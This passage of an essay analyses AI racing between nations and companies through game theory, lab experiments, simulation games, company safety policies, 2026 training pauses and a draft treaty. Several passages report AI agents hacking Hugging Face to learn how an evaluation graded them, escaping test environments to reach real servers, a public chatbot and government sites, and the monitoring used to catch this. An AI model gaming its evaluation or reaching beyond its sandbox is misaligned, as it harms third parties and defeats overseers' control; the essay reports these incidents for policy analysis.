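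That alone doesn't make racing safe. Suppose the runner-up gets 90 after a safe race, almost as much as the winner's 100. Racing is then better for both countries than joint restraint if the danger is below about 7.7%, and worse for both if it is higher. There is already some evidence of danger. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take such incidents seriously and look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be terrible but far less bad than extinction.

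Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against such dangers. Resilience would help whether or not anyone was racing, but it could also make racing more tempting. If better defences reduced the harm of a catastrophe from −100 to −20, a country would do better by racing alone than by joint restraint whenever the danger was below about 17%, up from 10%. Better defences could therefore move two countries from a trust dilemma, in which each is content to hold back as long as the other does, to a prisoner's dilemma.

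## Experiments on people who act for a group

A government that follows the reasoning in the last section decides whether to race based on the payoffs and how much it trusts its rival. Real officials may be less calculating, and acting for other people may change how they choose. Psychologists and economists have studied this by having students play similar games, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a group.

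### Groups and individuals in the same dilemma

Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, gave 398 British students a single choice between cooperating and competing. In the standard version, each side earned these credits, which the students could exchange for a reward:

| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 60 | 20 |
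| **Compete** | 80 | 40 |

Competing always adds 20 credits to one's own side and takes 40 from the other, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Some students believed they were playing against one other student. The rest believed they were in a group of about ten playing against another group. A majority vote would decide each group's choice, and every member would earn the credits shown. Nobody could discuss the choice.

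In this version, 43% of the individuals competed, compared with 69% of the group members. At those rates, two students would both compete 18% of the time as individuals and 48% of the time as group members. When both competed, each side would get 40 credits instead of the 60 it could have had.

In other versions, one side had more power than the other, either over its own earnings or over its opponent's. Across all versions, 63% of individuals and 74% of group members competed. The stronger side competed more often than the weaker one (80% versus 65%), which gives some reason to doubt that a clear leader in AI would be generous.

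Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals and found that groups were generally more competitive, a difference psychologists call the discontinuity effect. The effect was larger when the two sides' interests conflicted severely and when group members decided together. It was also larger when the players could talk freely, presumably because individuals make better use of a chance to reassure each other. It was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate. Governments can usually respond to what their rivals do, so experiments with a single choice may exaggerate how much more competitive groups are than individuals.

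Several explanations are possible. Group members may trust the other side less, or they may be greedier because they are less identifiable in a group or can count on each other's support. They may feel obliged to favour their own group, or tell themselves that they are competing for its sake. In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, group members reported more distrust than individuals did, and a stronger desire both to earn a lot and to earn more than the other side. Only the desire to earn more than the other side rose and fell with competition across all the conditions. This correlation doesn't prove that the desire made them compete.

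If it did, part of the discontinuity effect has little to do with common-sense morality, M. A student who wants her group to finish ahead is like a government that wants dominance for its own sake, and Parfit's argument doesn't apply to her.

### Answering to one's own side

Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) studied duty to the group more directly in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*. They seated 236 women students in separate cubicles on two sides of a laboratory. Each student talked to her opponent over a video link for a minute and then made one choice. Some played for themselves, while others expected to share their earnings equally with two students on their own side. Half the students expected to meet the two students on their side afterwards and discuss their choices.

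| Share who competed | Playing for themselves | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss their choice | 14% | 50% |
| Expected their choice to stay private | 17% | 26% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. Group members were much more likely than individuals to think that the others on their side wanted them to compete. But this belief predicted their behavior only when they expected to be held accountable for it.

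Parfit's conscientious parent would favour her child even if nobody ever found out. The students in this experiment may have been avoiding an awkward conversation, so the experiment is better evidence about accountability than about devotion. It is still relevant to governments, because they have to explain themselves to voters. Wildschut and colleagues also describe earlier research in which representatives who had to answer to their own side made fewer concessions and reached fewer agreements.

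According to Wildschut and Insko, earlier studies found that people who are prone to guilt compete less than others when they play for themselves, but more when they play for a group and are thinking about its members' welfare. Similarly, each of Parfit's two lawyers harms the other's client by being scrupulous about her own.

Discussion within a group may also push it towards competing. In an earlier experiment with groups of three, groups competed 91% of the time when two members initially wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48% of the time when two initially wanted to cooperate. One member who favoured competing could therefore often win over the other two.

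These findings may not hold everywhere, since most research on the discontinuity effect has used American students. In a bargaining study that Wildschut and colleagues cite, accountability made representatives with an individualistic outlook more competitive, but made those with a collectivist outlook more cooperative.

### Elected representatives

In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues had 630 German students play a game modelled on climate negotiations. In the simplest version, six players get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 90% chance of losing that money.

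In fifteen groups of six, each person played for themselves. Fifteen other groups of 18 students were each divided into six "countries" of three. One member of each country chose for all three, and the contributions and target were three times as large. In another fifteen groups of 18 students, each student played for themselves.

A computer picked the representatives for the first game at random, so they differed from the individual players in the groups of six only in acting for people who were watching them. Five of the 15 groups with representatives reached the target, compared with nine of the 15 groups of six. With so few groups, this difference could be due to chance, but the representatives also contributed significantly less. Five of the groups of 18 individuals also reached the target, so having representatives was no worse than letting everybody decide.

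The countries then held elections. After the first game, the representatives they re-elected had contributed less than the ones they voted out. Candidates also wrote pledges, and the winners were more likely than the students as a whole to have promised less than a fair share. The winners mostly kept their pledges. Selfish representatives who were re-elected stayed selfish in 34 of 42 cases.

Even so, the groups became more successful. The fairer representatives made up for the selfish ones' missing contributions in only four of the 15 groups in the first game, but in ten in the third. Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners, because they gave too little and left the others to choose between paying extra and probably losing everything. They conclude that extortion helped to prevent the simulated disaster, at least compared with selfishness that didn't lead others to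 pay more.

It would be rash to expect the same in AI. A fair representative could cover a missing €6 with €6 of her own, but a careful country can't easily make up for a rival's failure to test its systems. Although the representatives improved, over all three games they contributed a smaller share of what their groups needed than the six individual players did.

### When a shared disaster looms

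Milinski's game is closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma. If the other five players have each contributed €20, the sixth keeps €20 if she also contributes €20. If she contributes nothing, the fund falls short and she keeps only €4 on average.

When Milinski and other colleagues introduced the game in 2008, they varied the chance that players would lose their money if they missed the target. A player keeps €20 if everyone contributes a fair share. If nobody contributes anything, the amount she can expect to keep depends on the risk:

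| Chance of losing the money | Expected amount if nobody contributes |
|---|---|
| 90% | €4 |
| 50% | €20 |
| 10% | €36 |

Joint contribution is clearly worthwhile only when the risk is 90%. Even then, only about half the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the same version as its baseline. The 2016 experiment had a similar success rate, nine out of 15. So people can fail to prevent a very likely disaster even when they would all gain by preventing it.

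*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became less likely to give up when their group fell behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The players in these games knew exactly how much they had to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student got €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip a student contributed earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15.

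In some groups, everyone knew that they needed 150 chips, or 15 each, to avoid the loss. A student whose nine partners each gave 15 would end up with €32.50 if she also gave 15, but only €22.75 if she gave none. Before choosing, the students could propose a target and pledge an amount, although neither was binding. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. Half of the 20 knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten of those groups avoided it, compared with eight of the ten that knew its exact size.

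Groups did much worse when they didn't know the threshold. In another 20 groups, the students knew only that it was between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel set it after they had chosen. Loss was certain in 16 of those groups and at least 80% likely in the other four, and all 20 suffered it. The average group contributed fewer than 80 chips, about half as many as groups that knew the threshold. Nearly all the students who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged, but more than three-quarters of those who didn't know it gave less.

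The incentives explain most of this. Once a group has contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and gives each of the ten students, including her, €0.20. As in the ten-party example, each student does better by keeping her money, but whenever she saves €1 this way, the ten students together miss out on €2.

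Suppose each student must give all 20 chips or none. If nobody gives, each can expect to end up with €16. Six contributors could expect €14 each and seven €18 each, so Parfit's threshold *k*, the smallest number who gain by contributing together, is seven. Under Parfit's revised morality, R, a student who believed that six others would give everything should join them, although she could expect €25 by giving nothing. But about two-thirds of the students gave nothing or ten chips, so anyone who expected six full contributors would almost certainly have been wrong. R wouldn't have helped these groups unless it had also changed what their members expected of each other.

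Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), all the groups that knew the threshold succeeded, and groups generally did worse when they were uncertain about it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played Milinski's game in groups of six. Nine out of ten groups contributed at least $120 when they knew that was the threshold, but three out of ten did when they knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

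Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a warning halfway through. Narrowing the range to $84–$156 did little good, since four of ten groups reached $120. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the number to seven. The difference between seven groups and three could be due to chance, although the warning did significantly increase contributions. Even then, only two groups contributed the $132 needed to be certain of safety.

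The information may have to be very precise. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a later experiment from Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. None of the groups avoided the loss when students knew that the threshold was between 140 and 160 chips, but 40% did when they knew it was between 145 and 155.

AI developers are much more like the groups that didn't know the threshold. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its builders lose control of it, and there may be no single threshold. If the experiments are a guide, agreeing that a catastrophe would be terrible won't be enough to make rivals hold back. Tests that showed roughly where the danger begins might help, but a vague warning might change very little.

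Unlike students who stand to lose €15, governments have advisers and months to think, deal with each other repeatedly, and can inspect and punish, so we shouldn't expect them to succeed or fail at the same rates. The effect of an unknown threshold is more likely to carry over, because it depends on incentives that would be the same if the sums were a billion times larger. The discontinuity effect is harder to generalise, because it comes from the psychology of people who had often been in their group for less than an hour. An experienced diplomat might feel much less pressure to compete, or much more.

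### Simulated AI races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent the United States, China and AI companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, usually with eight to twelve players and lasting just under five hours on average. In at least 39 of them, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

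In each turn, the teams divide their research effort between projects and choose two other actions, such as hiring researchers, proposing a treaty or spying. They commit to their choices before they know what the other teams have chosen, and they can keep their actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

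The companies almost always raced when their research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which is the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman described.

Agreements to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. In almost all the games, the facilitator also gave a team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI the explicit option to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew a good deal about the risks.

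Cooperation usually came about only after governments had taken control of their companies or formed partnerships with them. It worked best when the players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on thorough inspections. Hurried deals near the end usually failed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that the two sides often also needed to guarantee each other's independence, because a country that expected to lose it had little reason to let its rival finish. Some games went better because the players paused before anyone had built the most advanced AI, though the facilitators thought this was perhaps less realistic.

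All of this comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also decided the outcome of each action, so a war in a game partly reflects what they thought would happen in reality. The players' choices are better evidence, but the players came mainly from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable representing China than a Western country or company. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI.

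The rules may also have encouraged cheating. A facilitator who privately asks a team whether it wants to break a treaty is suggesting that it might. Teams also often finished the most advanced AI on the last turn, so a team that delayed might have had no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a real government that delayed for six months would still have citizens to protect afterward.

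## How nations and firms make restraint conditional on others

No team in Intelligence Rising delayed its most advanced AI because of an imminent danger, but in 2026 OpenAI twice interrupted work on its most capable models without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Most written commitments by AI companies are more cautious. The companies promise to hold back in certain circumstances, which sometimes include what their competitors are doing. Parfit's revised morality, R, is also conditional. It requires a party to hold back only if it believes that enough others will, and none of the companies has adopted exactly this condition.

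### What the companies have promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A project would typically count as close if it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would hold back without requiring anyone else to do so first, and the rival would continue at full speed. The promise makes sense for a company that doesn't mind which careful developer wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a company would have an enmity near zero.

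OpenAI decides for itself which rivals are careful enough, however, and most companies can find some fault with a competitor. It is also unclear how much the promise still guides the company. OpenAI kept the Charter when it restructured in 2025 and still had it online in August 2026. But Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found nothing about stepping aside in the principles that the company published in April 2026. In that document, *Our principles*, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. His statement is vaguer than the Charter's promise, and it is a prediction rather than a commitment.

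OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its requirements on how dangerous a model is, not on a rival's progress. If a model could, for example, help a novice create a known biological threat, it reaches the High threshold, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help, it reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development, and must halt development until it has specified what they should be. These requirements apply whether or not other companies adopt similar ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

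Part of this commitment depends on what other developers do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and share evidence that it is. The company's leaders make the final decision, though the board can reverse it.

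The condition about overall risk is sensible for one company, but it could fail if many companies adopted it. Suppose one careless developer releases a dangerous model. Nine others then relax their safeguards, each raising the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If a rise of less than one point doesn't count as meaningful, all nine have met the condition, yet together they have raised the chance by 1.8 points. Parfit's charge that people ignore the effects of what they do together would be right here, though it was doubtful in the case of Ruth and Omar.

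According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it announced on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company didn't think it made sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic thought that following the old principle blindly in a competitive industry wouldn't make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside the company, thinks the whole strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

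In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to match its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The current version (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Rivals can therefore loosen Anthropic's obligations in two ways. If they lower their standards, Anthropic has a lower standard to match, and if one of them catches up, Anthropic no longer has to delay. The second is easier to defend than it looks, because in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models a leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, and both then proceed at a safe pace. But this works only if the rival is willing to proceed at that pace, and Anthropic's promise does nothing to make its rivals willing.

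In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google also starts by identifying levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without further protections, and then decides which protections to add. In an earlier version, the company described the safety of the most advanced AI as a global public good. It wrote that some protections would benefit society much less unless all the relevant organisations adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. It didn't say what it would do if half of them did. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current version is better than the last but still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

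Google had a good reason to worry about who else would join. If one company guards a dangerous model from thieves while another leaves an equally capable model unguarded, the thieves will take the second one, and the first company's precautions will achieve very little. For protections like these, Parfit's threshold *k* could be as high as the number of companies that have such models.

### Which rival to match

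The effect of a promise to match rivals depends on which rivals are matched. Suppose three companies put 8%, 6% and 2% of their computing power into safety work. If each matches the most careful of the three, they all end up at 8%. If each keeps matching the average of the other two, they converge on about 5.3%. If the first two only stay ahead of the least careful, they can fall to just over 2%.

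The least careful company would have much less influence under R. In the ten-party example, four governments ought to hold back together even while the other six race. A company following R would need to work out how many rivals are enough, and keep its promise as long as that many kept theirs. Kaplan's remark suggests asking instead whether anyone is still blazing ahead, and in an industry with a dozen developers, someone nearly always will be.

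R is also less demanding than the Preparedness Framework in that it requires nothing of a company whose rivals are all racing. OpenAI's basic commitment to halt at the Critical threshold has no such exception. That commitment is closer to the duty not to endanger outsiders, which applies whatever other people do.

### Pausing alone

OpenAI's first pause came after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August the company decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tried smaller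 ones.

OpenAI wrote that the new precautions to make its research systems more secure had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

In August, the rule about halting at the Critical threshold also had its first real test. OpenAI halted much of the work on Astra but let some training and evaluation continue under its strictest security rules. That complied with the framework only if those rules were good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was already rewriting the framework.

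The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It followed a smaller incident, in which an agent that was supposed to be looking up information exploited weak filtering in the system that translates web addresses and reached a public chatbot outside its test environment. The newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and abandoned the training run where the incident happened, but kept ChatGPT running as usual.

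OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live access to the internet.

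*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company later said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. If the company would otherwise have trained models without a break, it lost eleven days, or about 3% of a year's work. A close rival could gain from that, but probably not enough to decide the race.

There is little sign that other companies paused because OpenAI had. After the August announcement, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, and Axios observed that neither company was stopping. Anthropic did slow some work, but it would have had reason to do so even if OpenAI had never paused. It had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had got out of a badly configured test environment and reached real servers.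 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused some inessential training.

### Mending the boat and limiting the catch

OpenAI's pauses seem to have been mostly self-interested, like that of a fisherman who stays in harbour to mend a leaking boat. He leaves more fish for his neighbours, but he isn't limiting his catch for their sake. A company whose agents hack other businesses risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its own models, so it has selfish reasons to stop until it has fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed when it was satisfied with its own safeguards, without asking for anything from its rivals. If it had been contributing to a common good in Parfit's sense, it would have kept holding back after the point where this was best for its own people.

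The continuing cost of monitoring is harder to classify, because monitoring protects both OpenAI and companies like Hugging Face that its agents might otherwise break into. Even so, we wouldn't usually call a company public-spirited for stopping its agents from breaking into other people's computers. It ought to do that whether or not its rivals do, just as Ruth ought to slow down outside a school even if other parents speed.

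The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a week or two without ruining itself, but many people in the industry doubt that one company could go much further alone. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down on its own, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had called in June for a way to pause development worldwide.

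Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, each company already has a duty to slow down, however fast its rivals move. According to Outlook Business, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become more common until the industry has shared safety standards.

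OpenAI proposed such standards on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to change those limits over time. Every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first test would concern how well people can monitor a model. They suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as one measure of progress.

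This is closer to Parfit's joint promise than any company's present policy is, because each company would accept the same limits and know what its rivals had to do. But the proposal doesn't set the first threshold or specify what evidence would be enough to pass it. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, though it would be fair if the thresholds moved whenever a company reached one.

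OpenAI also hasn't settled who must join. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published safety policies, including companies in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none in China. If DeepSeek and Alibaba have to join before restraint is worthwhile for the others, American companies can't solve the problem among themselves. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore called for collective action by developers and for government measures to change their incentives, help them monitor one another and encourage international cooperation.

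### Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026 and agreed to share information on AI's dangers and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. But Trump later told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Condon quotes him as explaining that the country was "leading China by a lot" and would keep its lead.

The United States and China can share information about dangers without slowing down. If Chinese engineers discover a new way for agents to escape from a test environment, Americans are safer for knowing about it, and China loses little by telling them. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was also easy, because neither country would gain by handing the decision to a machine, whatever the other did. Neither had to rely much on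 the other's promise.

Slowing down is much harder, because each government might gain by letting only the other slow down. Trump's remark makes it harder still. A Chinese government that believed he would keep racing even if China held back would have no reason to hold back, under either common-sense morality or R. Shared information could still help indirectly. Barrett and Dannenberg's students did far better when they knew where the danger began, and two governments that compared their evidence might come closer to agreeing on where the danger from AI begins.

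### How many states would have to join

Parfit's threshold *k* treats all parties as equally important, but in AI they aren't. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its data and China about 15%.

Suppose two large states in the ten-party example each have 40% of the world's computing power and eight small states have 2.5% each. Each state's restraint lowers the shared risk in proportion to its computing power. A large state that holds back gives every people 4 units but takes 6 from its own people, while a small state that does so gives every people 0.25 units and takes 0.5 from its own.

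| States that hold back | Result for each large state that holds back | Result for each small state |
|---|---|---|
| One large state | −2 | 4 |
| Both large states | 2 | 8 |
| One large state and all eight small ones | 0 | 5.5 |
| All ten | 4 | 9.5 |

The threshold is 2, but only if the two are the large states. One large state would merely break even if all eight small states held back with it. So R would work better if it referred to groups instead of numbers. A state should hold back if it expects to belong to a group whose members all do better by holding back than they would if everyone raced.

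The small states get 8 units each without giving up anything. If they all joined, each would get 9.5, so under R they ought to join if they expect enough of the others to. But the large states don't have to wait for them.

The actual shares are less even. If, in the example, American restraint gave every people 7.5 units, the United States would face a dilemma only if it lost more than 7.5 units by holding back. Otherwise it ought to hold back for its own citizens' sake, whatever China did.

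But computing power may be a poor measure of danger. A country with 15% of the world's chips might still build a system that escapes human control, and then American restraint might only postpone the disaster. If no one benefited unless both countries showed restraint, they would be in a trust dilemma, because neither could gain by racing alone.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join.

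The treaty would cap the computation used to train a model at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Developers could use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations under supervision, and smaller amounts freely. People could keep using existing AI systems.

To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a facility that the coalition monitors. This threshold fits the limits on training, since sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, but about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do training that is supposed to be supervised, but could hardly train a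 forbidden model.

Those five years would shrink if researchers found more efficient methods. If efficiency tripled every year, then in three years a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as many today. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would check compliance by tracking chips from the factory, inspecting data centres, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers.

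Members would stop selling advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to countries outside the coalition. If one of those countries still tried to build superintelligence, members could take protective action, beginning with measures such as sanctions and going as far as sabotage or military force. MIRI believes the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admits that they don't yet have the will to.

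### Cheating, outsiders and power

The obvious objection is that a government could sign and then cheat. In the last but one section's example of two countries, joint restraint was worth 80 to each people. With a 5% danger, racing alone was worth 90, and a race between both countries was worth 35. Suppose a country cheats, and the other country starts racing too if inspectors catch it in time. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating is worth

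35*d* + 90(1 − *d*) = 90 − 55*d*

That is less than 80 if *d* is more than about 18%, so inspectors who caught one cheat in five would deter a government with these aims.

The result is much worse if a government values victory more highly. If victory is worth 200 to it, racing alone is worth 185 and racing against its rival is worth 80, the same as joint restraint. It would then lose nothing by getting caught, so it should cheat if it has any chance of escaping detection. A government that wants dominance for its own sake might reason like this, and no inspectors are perfect. The draft treaty's threats of sanctions and force are meant for such a government, since they can make getting caught worse than an ordinary race.

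Limits on research would be harder to verify than limits on chips, because a data centre needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, while a researcher can have an idea without any visible equipment. Governments could question scientists and reward informers, but closer monitoring would pose a greater threat to freedoms that people value for their own sake. Countries might also refuse to give rivals access to facilities that do military or commercial work.

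Outsiders also raise a moral problem. A country that never signed may object that the United States and China have no right to decide for everyone how far AI should go. Under R, it ought to join if it gains from the others' restraint and would still gain after doing its share. But a country that is better off when everyone races, like the well-protected one in the earlier example, has no such duty under R. To justify force against it, the coalition would have to argue that the country was putting other people in grave danger. That argument would be strong if the country's next training run had a serious chance of causing a worldwide disaster, but the coalition would have no case if it merely disliked the competition.

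The treaty would also give a few governments control over a valuable technology, since they would know where nearly all the world's advanced chips were and decide who could use them. If they later relaxed the limits for themselves, nobody else could compete. Even OpenAI's November proposal, which calls for limits, credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among the leading companies would also shut out competitors if it required safety tests that only companies of their size could afford.

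Racing can concentrate power too, since the winner might control a system that no one could resist. Joint restraint could reduce this risk if many countries helped run the inspections and the limits expired unless members renewed them. But other countries would have to place great trust in an international body strong enough to stop the United States and China from cheating, and they would have good reason to be cautious.

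### Deterrence instead of duty

Parfit distinguished moral solutions to these dilemmas, which change what people want to do, from political solutions, which change their circumstances so that cooperating is better for them anyway. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a political solution in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that saw a rival about to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the rival's project. Since both sides know this, neither can count on winning. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists between the great powers.

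A threatened state might start by spying on its rival's project and secretly interfering with training. It could then launch open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, bomb data centres. To make such a standoff more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build large data centres far from cities and allow some inspection, so that nobody attacks because of a misunderstanding.

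Suppose that an attack on a racing country's data centres would leave each people with 70 in the same example. If the attack succeeds with probability *q*, racing alone is worth

70*q* + 90(1 − *q*) = 90 − 20*q*

so the country does better to hold back if *q* is more than 50%. Its government needs no concern for foreigners and no belief in R. It only needs to think that its rival would probably attack and succeed.

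The rival must also be willing to attack. If it does nothing, its people's expected payoff is −5. An attack that was certain to stop the project but might start a war as bad as a catastrophe would be better for them only if the chance of war were below about 44%. A government might well accept a smaller risk, but it would also be imposing that risk on everyone else.

Deterrence worked in the Cold War partly because a missile launch is hard to miss. But a state may not know how close its rival is to a decisive lead in AI, and satellites won't show progress that comes from better methods. A state could also spread out, hide or bury its training sites. If each government thought its own project was well protected and its rival's was vulnerable, both would race, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on a project that was never close to succeeding.

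Such threats also wouldn't prevent accidents in projects that no rival has reason to attack. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, no one was about to dominate the world, so a foreign government would have had little reason to risk a war over it.
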